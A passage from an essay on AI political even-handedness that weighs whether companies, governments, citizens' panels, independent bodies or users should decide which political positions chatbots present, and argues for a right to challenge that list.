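Anthropic's later *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models on prompts "from across the political spectrum", but it still doesn't specify which positions the spectrum includes. In the same update, Anthropic promises Brazilian users a banner with election information but doesn't report how even-handedly Claude treats the sides in Brazilian politics.

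### Companies

There is a practical case for leaving the list to developers. They know how their models work, can revise an answer within days, and have to respond to questions that no legislature or panel has considered. Users who dislike one company's list can also try another's chatbot.

The company then judges its own product, a problem Hall compares to letting students grade their own exams. He also reports that AI models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In his team's survey from the summer of 2025, people rated Grok's answers as the most left-leaning of any major model's, while Anthropic's automated test gave Grok 4 one of the highest scores for even-handedness. The two studies measured different things and may have used different versions of Grok, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a company could choose whichever kind of test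 made its model look better.

Companies also have reasons to please whoever holds power. Axios reported that they were adjusting their policies to placate Republican critics even before the White House order. A list of sides that changes after each election would be hard to defend as neutral.

Anthropic has partly answered this objection by publishing the test's prompts and method so that others can rerun or change them. It has also asked three outside organisations to review how Claude handles political conversations and free expression. Outsiders can therefore find a missing side, but Anthropic still decides whether to add it.

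### Governments

An elected government can claim a mandate that a company lacks, and it can apply one rule to every developer. Its decisions can also be challenged in court, which is how Volt got the Wahl-O-Mat changed.

However, the governing party is a side in most of the disputes on the list. Stevens quoted an earlier judgment that said Congress had preferred private broadcasters because it thought government censorship would be "the most self-serving, the most difficult to restrain". A government that could define the sides on immigration could leave out the most effective criticism of its policy.

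The best reply is to limit governments to regulating procedure. A law could require developers to publish their criteria in advance and apply them consistently, without saying which positions qualify. The federal rules on private election debates worked roughly this way. Even a procedural rule could push developers towards refusing political questions, as the cancelled debate in Nebraska suggests, so regulators would have to count refusals as well as omissions. Stevens, however, thought the Nebraska network would probably have held the debate if it had known that it only needed to set its criteria beforehand.

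### Citizens' panels

A panel of ordinary people has less to gain from the list of sides than a company or a governing party does. AI companies have already experimented with public input. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, mention citizens' assemblies run by Meta, an OpenAI fund for research on democratic processes, and an exercise in which Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude.

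Somebody has to choose the panel, so the question of who decides comes up again. Cohen and Suzor add that the relevant public for a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it, and that panel members often know too little about the lives of people outside the panel. The organiser also sets the agenda. Studies they cite found that companies tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, after making the important decisions. A panel that could reword the description of each side but not add a side would have little power over which sides count.

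An organiser who selects a panel by lottery must still choose the population to draw from, such as a country's adult residents, but doesn't need to know the sides on any issue. The panel can then identify them. If the organiser adds quotas for liberals and conservatives, as PARETO did, the organiser has already chosen one division before the panel meets.

A lottery's main weakness is that it can leave out small groups. A random panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The panel could compensate by hearing witnesses from groups that ask to speak, as long as the company didn't choose the witnesses.

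Hall's simpler suggestion is to ask a representative sample of Americans whether answers seem slanted. He found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people saw as unslanted. Hall discloses that he advises Meta on unrelated matters, but his proposal would take power away from companies. Such a survey is a good check on how answers treat the large camps, but it is less useful for finding omissions, since most respondents won't notice that a view they have never encountered is missing. Cohen and Suzor similarly argue that, in polls generally, most people may fail to recognise a threat that only a marginalised group experiences.

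### Independent bodies

A standing body could build expertise and apply the same criteria for years, which a panel that meets for a weekend can't do. It could also compare several companies' lists and notice if they all left out the same group.

But somebody has to appoint and fund it, and its members may share the assumptions of their profession. Hall wants outside organisations to check whether companies explain their methods clearly. He doesn't want them to impose a single answer, because he fears an "expert"-driven monoculture.

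Formal independence doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The governor of Arkansas appointed the eight members of the television commission for eight-year terms and could remove them only for good cause. The commission left programming to professional staff to keep politics out of it, and the jury found no political pressure in Forbes's case. But the staff worked without written criteria. An independent body therefore needs a published rule as much as a company does. It has less reason to bend the rule, though, particularly if it only reviews lists that somebody else has drawn up.

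### Users

If users pick the sides, no central authority has to. Someone who wants to compare socialist and libertarian views on housing can ask for that, and no developer has to decide whether either view is significant.

But people can only ask for positions they know about, which was the flaw in the Wahl-O-Mat's limit of eight parties. Users might also choose only sides they like. Cross-group approval is meant to give opponents a shared source, which is harder if each reads an answer built from a different list of sides.

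The revised Wahl-O-Mat offers a way to combine the two. Users can compare themselves with every party, with a selection, or only with the parties in parliament. A chatbot could likewise give everyone the same default answer, use one closing sentence to name the positions it left out, and expand on any of them when asked. Someone other than the user would still have to decide whose approval shapes the default answer.

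### The right to challenge the list

Contestability means that people outside an organisation can challenge its decisions and that the organisation has to respond. Cohen and Suzor argue that AI companies need contestability as well as public consultation, because a consultation can reach agreement by leaving somebody out. They say it requires that people can organise, that power is divided so the decision-maker doesn't also judge the complaint, and that challengers have information from sources besides the company.

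This eases the regress because the first list no longer has to come from a perfectly chosen group. The people it omits can help correct it, even if they weren't part of the original population. A migrant whom the survey missed, or a Mexican family affected by American deportation policy, could complain through an advocacy group.

The precedents suggest that speed matters. The court ruled for Volt 17 days after that year's Wahl-O-Mat went online, with time left before the election. Forbes's case ended five and a half years after the debate, far too late for a victory to have helped his campaign. A chatbot's answer can reach millions of people in a week, so a year-long review would be nearly useless to a group in the middle of a political fight.

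Somebody still has to hear the complaint, so the question of who decides remains. But the reviewer has a narrower job than the person who drew up the list. If the published threshold is 10% and a group produces a survey that puts it at 12%, the reviewer only has to check that the survey is sound. Disputes about whether a movement is extremist, or whether a small group's stake is large enough to make up for its size, would be much harder to settle, and people would reasonably care who the reviewer was.

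Challenges also favour groups with money, lawyers and time. Cohen and Suzor point out that the work of activism is already shared unequally, and think companies that want more participation will have to help pay for it. Undocumented migrants may be afraid to complain, and future generations can't complain. A right to challenge the list is therefore no substitute for looking for missing groups, for example by surveying migrants separately.

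But if complaints are easy to make, organised campaigns could flood the reviewer with invented sides. Arkansas dealt with a similar difficulty by using two thresholds. Forbes needed 2,000 signatures to get onto the ballot, but much more support to get into the debate. A developer could set a low bar for reviewing a complaint and a higher one for giving a group its own approval score. A group that cleared only the low bar could still get a false description corrected or its position added to the closing line.
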